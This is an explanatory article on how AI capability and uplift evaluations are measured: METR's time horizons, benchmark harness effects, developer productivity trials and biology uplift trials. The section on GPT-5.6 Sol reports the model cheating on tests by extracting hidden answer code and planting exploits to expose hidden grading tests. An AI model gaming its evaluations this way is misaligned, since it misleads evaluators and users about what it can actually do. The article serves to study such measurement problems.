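*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. METR timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it, not how long the model can keep working. METR found that the time people need for a task predicts well whether a model will succeed, and suggests that models struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

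To find the horizon, METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the successes and failures. If t is the human time for a task, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

The estimate is reliable when the suite has many tasks on both sides of h. For a strong model, few tasks are long enough to make it fail regularly, and the results on those few determine where the curve crosses 50%. Suppose a suite has tasks of only two lengths, 4 hours and 16 hours, and a model succeeds in 90% of its runs on the shorter ones. In ten runs on the longer tasks, it succeeds honestly three times, fails twice and cheats five times. The fitted horizon is then

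- about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure (3 successes in 10),
- about 22 hours if the tester drops those runs (3 in 5),
- about 171 hours if cheating counts as success (8 in 10).

Five runs have changed the estimate by a factor of 15. The last estimate is more than ten times the length of the longest task in the suite, so it depends on the shape of the curve beyond the range of the data.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the runs in which it cheated

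This happened on a larger scale when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests used to grade it. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had run with its standard harness.

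METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding the runs in which it cheated raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours.

Counting cheating as failure measures how often a user would get an honest solution. Dropping the runs in which Sol cheated assumes that it would have done about as well on them as on the rest. That assumption is doubtful if Sol cheated mainly when it was stuck, because those runs would probably have been failures. Excluding trial participants who never opened the AI tool creates the same problem. Counting cheating as success measures whether Sol could get a passing score by any means, which is weak evidence of whether it could do the work.

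If METR caught all the cheating, Sol's score without cheating would fall between the first and last figures, since it would have solved somewhere between none and all of the runs in which it cheated. But any cheating that METR missed would make even the 11.3 hours too high. METR adds that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might have found a different rate.

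METR considered none of the three figures robust because the result depended too heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. Dropping the runs with cheating left no data for several informative long tasks, and the 270-hour estimate was well beyond the range in which METR trusts its task suite. METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models in software and research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

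OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve METR's report. METR said that it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result, but it warned readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on confidential information. METR judged that Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that can improve itself. This finding doesn't establish the stronger claim in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that Sol did not reach the lower "High" threshold either.

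News reports mostly passed on the uncertainty, although they emphasised different things. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* led with the cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) led with the scoring, and R&D World included the very wide interval around the 71-hour figure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compared the 11.3-hour figure with the results of two Anthropic models, putting it on a par with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. It then likened METR's test to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 in boots. If the result depends that much on the scoring rules, the comparison with the other models is shaky too.

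METR's estimate for the earlier GPT-5.4 also depended on how cheating was scored. Smith's AI-generated news article, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, gives the estimate as 5.7 hours with cheating counted as failure and 13 hours with it counted as success. By those figures, counting cheating as success more than doubled GPT-5.4's horizon, compared with an increase of about 24 times for Sol.

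In November, METR published new capability measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The longer tasks address the shortage that made Sol's estimate unstable. The open-ended tasks again require judgement in scoring, because no program can check the answers. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

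### Half the time or four times in five

Even with an agreed rule on cheating, the success rate is a matter of choice. A horizon can refer to tasks that a model completes 50% of the time, or 80%, or any other share. For a success rate p, the curve gives

horizon at p = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β).

If doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success (β = 1), the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so Sol's would be 2.8 hours instead of 11.3. If doubling the length cuts the odds by only about 30% (β = 0.5), the 80% horizon is a sixteenth of the 50% horizon, or 42 minutes. These slopes are only illustrative, but they show how the same runs can give a horizon of more than a working day or less than an hour, depending on the success threshold. The threshold can also change how two models rank, because a model whose success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer may lead at 50% and trail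 at 80%.

Which success rate to use depends on the purpose. A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs a high success rate, and even 80% may be too low. For someone who can try repeatedly and easily recognise success, 50% is high, since at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time. This is some reason to use the lower rate when assessing dangerous abilities. The 50% point is also easier to estimate, because a few faulty tasks distort it less.

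Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that charts of this kind badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He cites internal OpenAI data showing that the 80% horizon on real research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend had implied. His main objection is that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can grade. Comparing OpenAI's 80% figure with METR's better-known 50% figure changes both the kind of task and the success rate, so the gap is larger than either change alone would produce.

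### Harnesses and missing tasks in other tests

Score changes as large as Astra's are unusual, but smaller ones are common. Epoch AI, which found published scores mostly accurate when it checked them, also measured how the harness affects scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Developers often announce much smaller leads. For instance, OpenAI's table for Astra shows it 0.4 points ahead of Opus 5 on DeepSWE, another programming benchmark.

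Epoch AI also noted that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench problems. There can be good technical reasons to leave out a problem, such as a test that won't run. But a model that scored 75% on those 477 could score anywhere from 71.6% to 76.2% on all 500, depending on the other 23.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. The leaderboard had excluded nine tasks in which a fallback model had replaced Fable. If Fable's score was about 50%, full marks on those nine would have cut Astra's lead to 1.8 points, and zeros would have widened it to 9.2. The exclusion could therefore have changed the size of the lead substantially, but probably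 not which model led.

On another new test, excluding tasks did change the winner. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 11 valuable fields, from chip design to law. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, and GPT-6 Astra came third with 9.6%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report, explains that safety filters held back both models in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment. Without those three fields, Astra comes first. Counting refusals as failures makes sense for comparing products, because a customer who needs help in biology gets nothing from a refusal. But the resulting score is too low for judging what a model could do if someone removed its filters.

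The conditions behind a reported score can change after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement from 3 September. Astra's reported rate of false statements on an internal test fell from 4.2% to 2%, then returned to 4.2%. Sol's score on a new cybersecurity test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI traced the increase to a reasoning level that customers can't buy, and its table now shows 5.5% again. An earlier draft for journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, the same as ARC Prize's adapter result at maximum effort. The published version gave 99.9%.

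OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact model version, harness and run, and that its corrected scores were its best estimates. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, suspected that companies rerun tests under different conditions until the numbers improve. The revisions don't settle which explanation is right, since some of them raised Anthropic's scores. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes but wanted companies to state what changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

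## METR's trials of AI help for programmers

A benchmark score doesn't show whether a model helps people do their jobs. METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon estimates, has tested this in two randomised trials with experienced programmers. In the first, from early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, a figure that critics and news reports repeated widely. The second trial, which METR reported in February 2026, suggested that AI made programmers faster, but so many of them avoided working without AI that METR considers the data unreliable.

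### How the 2025 trial worked

Earlier experiments had mostly found that AI helps programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, cite two that reported speedups of 56% and 21%. Both used artificial tasks, one of which was to write a very basic web server, something AI models had probably seen many times in training. Other studies counted lines of code or submitted changes, which can increase without more work getting done, for instance if the AI writes wordier code. METR instead timed programmers doing real work.

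METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the project had about 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed tasks of up to two hours, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They did the tasks in any order they liked, usually recorded their screens, and reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

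METR randomised tasks rather than people, so it could compare each developer's work with AI to the same developer's work without it. This is important with only 16 participants, because some programmers are much faster than others.

The 136 tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer on average than the 110 without. By chance, the AI-allowed tasks were slightly harder, judging by how long the developers had expected them to take without AI. After adjusting for this, Becker and colleagues estimated an increase of 19% (95% confidence interval +2% to +39%), which is the study's headline figure. The adjustment is hard to fault because the developers made their forecasts before they knew which tasks would allow AI.

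The developers had forecast that AI would cut their task times by 24%, and after the trial they estimated that it had cut them by 20%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, while the developers believed it had taken about 80. METR also offered 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists money for accurate predictions. The economists predicted a 39% reduction and the machine-learning specialists 38%, so both groups were further off than the developers. Although the developers were wrong about AI's effect on task times, they were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longest (the correlation between forecast and actual times was about 0.6).

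### Possible explanations and objections

The screen recordings partly show where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They also spent a somewhat larger share idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found some evidence for five: the developers' excessive optimism about AI, their familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, the AI's unreliability, and its lack of unwritten knowledge about each project. They warned that the trial was too small to test these separately, and checking 21 explanations also makes false positives more likely.

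Some readers blamed the slowdown on inexperience, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. But those who had used it were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours of use. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because each involves only a handful of people. Domenic Denicola, a participant who maintains jsdom, which imitates much of a web browser in code, also doubted this explanation. He had little experience with AI agents but found Cursor's easy to learn.

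Denicola completed 19 tasks and was allowed to use AI on nine of them. The AI kept ignoring the style of the existing code, got stuck in loops over simple errors, and at one point defended a constant it had made up. One AI-allowed task took more than four hours instead of the 30 minutes he had expected. He wondered whether METR had been unlucky with such tasks, but he had misjudged others in both directions, with and without AI. He also offers a plausible reason why developers thought AI made them faster. Getting the agent to do repetitive work felt like a game and was more fun than typing out similar code. Without AI, he concentrated unusually hard because he knew that someone might watch the recording. If others did the same, the trial may have compared AI-assisted work with unaided work that was better than in most offices.

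The design also has weaknesses. Developers chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI, so they could have left one kind for the end of a tiring day. They sometimes worked on several tasks at once, so one task could affect the time another took. They also reported their own times, knowing whether they had used AI. Of the 128 recordings METR labelled in detail, it dropped 54 from the analysis of how developers spent their time because the developer had broken the rules on AI, the recording was faulty, or the reported time was off by more than 20%. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown with other outcome measures and statistical methods, which makes a large error less likely. But because the interval starts at +2%, a small bias would be enough to remove the evidence of a slowdown.

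### Why METR's chart says "slowdown"

The trial indicated that AI slowed these developers down and that they wrongly believed it had sped them up. METR thought the second finding was more robust. Even the low end of the interval, 2% more time, is 22 percentage points away from the 20% saving the developers believed they had made. METR also expected people in many other settings to misjudge AI's help, but suspected that the slowdown might not hold for other ways of working or for later models.

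In an essay on how it communicates its research, METR explains why it put the slowdown in the title of its main chart. It had considered "Developers Overestimate Speedup" but thought this understated an effect it had measured and trusted. Many of its researchers believed that AI was advancing quickly, and METR had recently published time horizons that supported this view. If they were overestimating AI, playing down the slowdown would have passed their error on to readers. METR also decided against a neutral title because it expected many people to see only the chart and draw their own conclusions. It started from "AI Slows Down Developers" and added as much context as it could to the title and subtitle, including the developers' experience and the size of the projects.

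This was a good reason to publish an unwelcome result prominently, and it is evidence against the idea that METR chose the framing to suit its views. But as a result, the number people remembered was the less robust of the two findings, and the one that better AI tools would make outdated sooner.

The trial results conflict less with METR's time horizons than they appear to. When METR had agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt some of the projects' tasks alone, the agents often got the central function right but left out documentation, tests or the required formatting. A benchmark that only checks whether the code works would miss these faults, but a developer has to fix them before the project accepts the code. In March 2026, METR also reported in research notes that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of newer agents' solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

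### How others cited the 19%

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry's claims, called the result "shocking". But in *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think*, Marcus (2025) wrote that "IF this is a general, replicable finding", it would be a serious blow to the most successful use of generative AI. He then quoted METR's caveats at length, including that it expected AI to help more on smaller projects and that the result could change quickly. METR had already advised against treating the finding as general, so anyone who repeated Marcus's sentence without the "if" would have made a claim that METR rejected.

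Davison's article in IBM's newsletter, *Does AI really make coding faster?*, largely accepted the result, although IBM sells AI products and had some reason to dispute it. She wrote that coding assistants "might actually slow developers down" and explained that the participants knew their projects well. Of the two IBM employees she asked for comment, one thought the tools might be less useful than the hype suggested, and the other called the result relevant but warned against concluding that AI is useless. She also quoted Nate Rush of METR, who pointed out that the trial measured time, which is only one aspect of productivity.

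IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reported the trial in one sentence, which said that "some developers" took 19% more time on assigned tasks. This correctly describes a change in time and doesn't generalise to all programmers. It leaves out that the developers were experts working on code they knew well, with tools from early 2025. The word "assigned" could also suggest that METR had set the work, when the developers had chosen it themselves.

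IT Brew reported mainly on a study of more than 100,000 developers by researchers at MIT and the Wharton School. AI agents that worked alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741%, but software releases by only 20%. Companies and sceptics could each report only the figure that suits them. The difference also supports METR's decision not to measure productivity by lines of code. In METR's own trial, developers wrote 47% more code per hour of expected work when they could use AI, although the tasks took longer.

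### The follow-up, and the people who stayed away

METR began a second trial in August 2025. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out longer jobs with less supervision. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported problems with the trial in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. It had collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. For those ten, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval −38% to +9%). For the 47 new developers, who included people working on smaller and newer projects, tasks took 4% less time (−15% to +9%). Neither result is statistically significant.

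METR thinks AI probably saved developers more time in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more. The main difficulty was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI and had several ways to avoid doing so.

The easiest way for developers to avoid working without AI was to withhold tasks. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Withholding such tasks can lower the estimated time saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves 20% overall. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks on which AI helps, METR sees only the remaining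 seven, on which AI saves about 7%.

Random assignment can't correct this selection, because it happens after the developer has decided which tasks to submit. The comparison is still fair for the submitted tasks, but they no longer represent the developer's work as a whole.

Others declined to take part, since joining meant doing about half of the submitted work without AI. If those who refuse are the ones who gain most from AI, the trial will underestimate the average gain. METR had listed this as a possible problem in the first trial, but it became more common in the second. METR's pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made it worse, since the higher rate might have persuaded some enthusiastic AI users to put up with the inconvenience.

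Developers could also submit a task and then not finish it. Some were less likely to complete tasks if METR had forbidden AI, and one developer completed none of those tasks. This is more serious, because it undoes part of the random assignment. If developers mainly give up on the longest tasks without AI, the unaided tasks they finish will be shorter than average, so unaided work will look faster than it is and the time AI saves will look smaller than it is.

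The argument that these problems bias the estimate downwards depends on developers recognising the tasks on which AI helps them most. The first trial gives some reason to doubt that they can, since its participants were wrong about whether AI helped them. But someone can overestimate the average saving and still be right that a 20-hour chore will go much faster with an agent. METR also says that the problems affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. Separately, developers who did other work while an agent was running found it hard to say how long a task had taken, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

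METR therefore describes its estimates as probably a lower bound on AI's benefit to these developers. This is a judgement about bias. The estimates are still uncertain because of chance, and both intervals include a slowdown of a few per cent.

The change between the trials is somewhat better evidence that AI had improved. If tasks went from taking 19% more time with AI to taking 18% less, the ratio of time with AI to time without it fell by about 31%. A rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent gives an interval of about 5% to 50% for that fall. However, the first estimate covers all 16 original developers, while the second covers only the ten who came back, who did different tasks for less pay.

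### Time, speed and the minus sign

After the update, some posts claimed that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, pointed out that METR had not claimed this. The 18% comes from the ten returning developers, and the larger group of new developers had a much smaller saving. Weighting the two results by precision gives a combined saving of about 6%, with an interval from about 17% less time to 5% more. The claim of an 18% speedup therefore overstates the certainty of the result, although the true effect is quite possibly larger than 18%, since METR thinks its data probably understate the saving.

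Bowley, by contrast, slightly overstated the case when he wrote that developers now won't work without AI. Some developers refused to take part in METR's trial, but 57 did take part.

The posts also treated a change in time as a change in speed. If AI changes the time for a task by a fraction S, it changes the speed by

1 / (1 + S) − 1.

Speed is the inverse of time, so a task that takes 19% more time is done at 1/1.19, or 84%, of the original speed, which is 16% slower. A task that takes 18% less time is done at 1/0.82, or 122%, of the original speed, which is 22% faster. The percentage changes in time and speed are close for small effects, but the gap grows quickly for larger ones, since a 50% cut in time is a 100% increase in speed.

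| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Change in speed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast, 2025 | −24% | +32% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards, 2025 | −20% | +25% |
| Measured, 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) | −16% (−28% to −2%) |
| Measured in follow-up, returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | +22% (−8% to +61%) |
| Measured in follow-up, new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | +4% (−8% to +18%) |

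Sina's *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026), a Chinese news item, mistakenly says in its headline that writing code with AI lowers developers' efficiency by 19%, though the article correctly says that the tasks took 19% more time. It appeared in July 2026, a year after the first trial's results and five months after METR published the second trial's. Fewer people seem to have heard about the update than about the original study. The blog post *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) says that the first study had been "all over the place", but its writer discovered the February update only months later.

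METR's wording adds to the confusion. In the 2025 paper, a positive number means that tasks took longer with AI, and a negative number means they took less time. METR says in a footnote that calling these changes "slowdown" and "speedup" is "a mild abuse of language", because those words refer to rates. The February update then reported "a speedup of -18%". This literally describes a slowdown, but METR meant that tasks took 18% less time with AI.

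At least one academic review, *Vibe Coding* (2026), appears to have read the follow-up's estimate of −18% for the original developers as a slowdown. It describes the estimate as "essentially unchanged" from the first trial, which had found a 19% slowdown. By METR's convention, a negative number means that AI saved time, so the estimate had changed direction. Denicola also reversed the sign, giving the first trial's interval as roughly −40% to −2%, which would mean that AI had saved time.

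### What METR has measured since

METR's plans after the second trial included shorter experiments with higher pay, better surveys, and the same tasks for everyone. Its research notes through November 2026 don't include another comparison of developers working with and without AI.

Surveys avoid the problem of refusals because respondents don't have to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. METR had expected such a gap because AI encourages people to take on jobs they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needs it.

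METR doubts that the survey answers are accurate. Seven people gave figures of ten or more on at least two of the questions about value. METR could check public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Its own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. As far as METR knows, that trial is the only study to have compared people's estimates with measured times for the same work. It is a reason to distrust the survey's figures, but it involved 16 people and tools that are now old, so it can't show how much to subtract from them.

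METR has also tried to estimate time savings from records of what its staff typed to Claude Code. That analysis covered only seven people over one month and excluded work they did with other AI tools.

The newest result comes from a pilot experiment reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants each spent eight hours speeding up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model further training. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which METR reports as a 1.8-fold speedup.

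This design avoids two of the follow-up's main problems, because nobody had to work without AI and nobody could hold back the tasks for which AI was most useful. But the 1.8 figure compares one AI model with another on a single task. It doesn't measure how much faster people worked with either model than without AI, so quoting it as the benefit of using AI would be misreporting it.

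## Trials of AI help with dangerous biology

A company that sells AI to programmers hopes trials will show that it helps them a lot, but usually hopes to find that it doesn't help people make biological weapons. A falsely reassuring result about weapons could do much more harm than a false alarm. OpenAI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Active Site have each run a controlled trial of AI help with dangerous biology. People have cited the results as evidence that AI gives no help, a little help, or enough help to justify stricter safeguards.

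### GPT-4 and "at most a mild uplift"

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 and the internet, while the other half could use only the internet. Everyone completed five written tasks, one on each stage of creating a biological threat. Specialists from the firm Gryphon Scientific scored the answers for accuracy on a ten-point scale, without knowing who had used GPT-4.

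With GPT-4, the average accuracy score was 0.88 points higher among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students. Completeness scores were 0.82 and 0.41 points higher, respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

The larger gain among experts doesn't show that AI helps experts more, because the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. OpenAI had given the experts a special version that answered dangerous questions directly. The students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The experts' result is therefore closer to a test of what the model knows, while the students' result also depends on the refusals built into the product.

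A nonsignificant result can't establish the upper limit implied by "at most". OpenAI acknowledged that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects, and its summary gives the average gains without confidence intervals.

Others stated the conclusion more strongly. A newsletter item, *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, called GPT-4 "no more risky than online search", and a forum post was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*. Semafor's *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* was closer to the result, and repeated a suggestion from Gizmodo that OpenAI wanted to calm lawmakers. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought even OpenAI's wording might overstate what the trial had established.

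### Marcus's objection

Marcus argued soon after publication that OpenAI's data should worry people. He mainly criticized OpenAI's use of the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Chan made much the same criticism later that year.

The correction guards against finding a significant result just by making many comparisons. OpenAI made 50, comparing the groups on five measures for each of five tasks, among both experts and students. Without a correction, about two or three would be significant by chance even if GPT-4 had no effect.

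But a stricter threshold also hides real effects. Suppose GPT-4 raised experts' scores on a task by 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call a large effect. With 25 people in each group, a one-sided test (one that looks only for an improvement) would miss this effect

- about 13% of the time at the usual threshold of 0.05,
- about 34% of the time at 0.01, the corrected threshold for five tests,
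- about 66% of the time at 0.001, the corrected threshold for 50 tests.

Marcus argued that the correction for multiple comparisons was unnecessary because the trial had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people's answers more accurate. OpenAI supported his argument in a footnote, which acknowledged that the difference would have been statistically significant if OpenAI had assessed only total accuracy and so made no correction. That is strong evidence against reading the result as "no effect", but it doesn't show that the effect was large, since a modest effect can also be statistically significant.

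Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He noted that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to five coin tosses all coming up tails, which has a probability of 1 in 32. But the same people did all five tasks. If the more skilled experts happened to be in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to score higher on every task, so the five results aren't independent like coin tosses.

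Marcus also wrote that experts were four times more likely to succeed at one task with GPT-4. That ratio comes from 4 successes among 25 experts with GPT-4 and 1 among 25 without it. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a one-sided P value of about 0.17, and an approximate 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.5 to 33. Marcus also picked the task after seeing the results for all five, a practice the correction is meant to discourage.

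Those counts come from a separate analysis in which OpenAI treated a score of 8 or more as a reason for concern. More people reached that score with GPT-4 on almost every task, but again no difference was significant. Marcus objected that the threshold was arbitrary and that splitting a ten-point scale in two discards information. Splitting the scale does make an effect harder to detect, but there is good reason to look at high scores, because only a 10 counted as completing the task, and a rise from 3 to 4 may make nobody more dangerous. The choice of 8 in particular doesn't seem to have hidden anything, since OpenAI got similar results with 7, and very few people scored 9 or 10 on most tasks.

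### Which mistake costs more

OpenAI intended the trial as a "tripwire", an early warning that a model might help people do harm. It wrote that false negatives (missed effects) could be much worse than false positives in such a test, and it warned against relying on statistical significance alone. Yet it used a correction that makes false negatives more common, and it based its headline conclusion on the corrected result.

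If, in the invented example above, a large effect and no effect are equally likely beforehand, and missing a large effect does ten times as much damage as a false alarm, then the expected damage from a test at the 0.001 level is about five times that from a test at 0.05. The stricter test would be better only if a false alarm did at least eleven times as much damage as a missed effect.

False alarms in safety testing can also do harm, because a company that reacts to one may delay a useful model or add filters that refuse harmless questions from biologists. Marcus asked for a larger group of experts and a single pre-registered test with no correction for multiple comparisons. These changes would have reduced both false alarms and missed risks.

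### 153 novices in a laboratory

Active Site later ran a trial with a single pre-registered main test, although it had novices do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI beforehand.

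The trial had five tasks, all with low-risk materials. The primary endpoint was completing the three that the researchers considered the core of producing a virus: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Active Site's public summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, explains that the endpoint required all three because someone who fails at one of them can't produce a virus. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had submitted them.

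In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Only nine people completed the sequence across both groups, so small changes in the count would have a large effect. If two more members of the AI group had succeeded, its rate would have been 7.8% and the ratio 1.18.

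Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the sequence, which would have given them a 90% chance of a significant result. Far fewer people completed it, and the researchers calculated that this left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. At the internet group's success rate, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubled success rate.

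Specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would succeed. The trial's results contradict this forecast if the effect is measured as a difference, but not if it is measured as a ratio. The predicted gain of 15 percentage points is well above the trial's interval for the difference, which runs from −9.9 to +6.9 points. But the forecast also implied that AI would multiply a novice's chance of success by 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial did clearly show that the forecasters had underestimated how hard the work was.

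### What the researchers registered

Hong and colleagues registered the trial, including its primary outcome and a one-sided test, before participants began. They registered the detailed analysis plan after the trial had started but before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI. By then they had replaced the planned test with Fisher's exact test because so few people had succeeded.

After the trial had ended, the researchers also changed a success criterion that affected the primary endpoint, lowering the quantity required for virus production to a fifth of the original level. They explained that participants had received too little material to reach the original level, and they based the new one on what their own staff could achieve. They made the change before unblinding, when they didn't yet know how the groups compared, so they couldn't have chosen it to favour one group. They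 reported the change in the paper.

One of the trial's funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The forum had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say they consulted the funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it. The blinding and the registered endpoint also make it unlikely that anyone steered the main result towards zero, but they couldn't compensate for the small number of completions.

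### Where the figure of 1.4 comes from

The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). When Hong and colleagues counted only people who had attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference became statistically significant. However, excluding people for poor attendance weakens the random assignment.

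Hong and colleagues had decided in advance not to correct the individual task results for multiple comparisons. They argued, much as Marcus had, that a correction would be too conservative. In the full group, none of the differences was significant even without a correction.

The researchers then combined the five tasks in an unplanned, or post-hoc, analysis. They used a Bayesian model, which starts from rough assumptions about plausible effects and updates them with the data. They assumed that AI's effects on the tasks were related, so results from tasks that many people completed also informed the estimates for tasks that few completed. They also accounted for differences in skill between participants. According to this model, AI makes a novice about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the effect with 95% probability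 if the model is right, is 0.74 to 2.62. The model puts the probability that AI helps at all at about 85%.

This analysis uses much more of the data than the primary endpoint, which doesn't count participants who completed only one or two core tasks. The pooling is sensible, and the other models the researchers tried gave broadly similar overall estimates. But the researchers turned to this analysis after finding that completion rates were low, so it deserves less trust than a registered analysis with the same interval. The estimate is for one typical task, and for completing all three core tasks the model gives a ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

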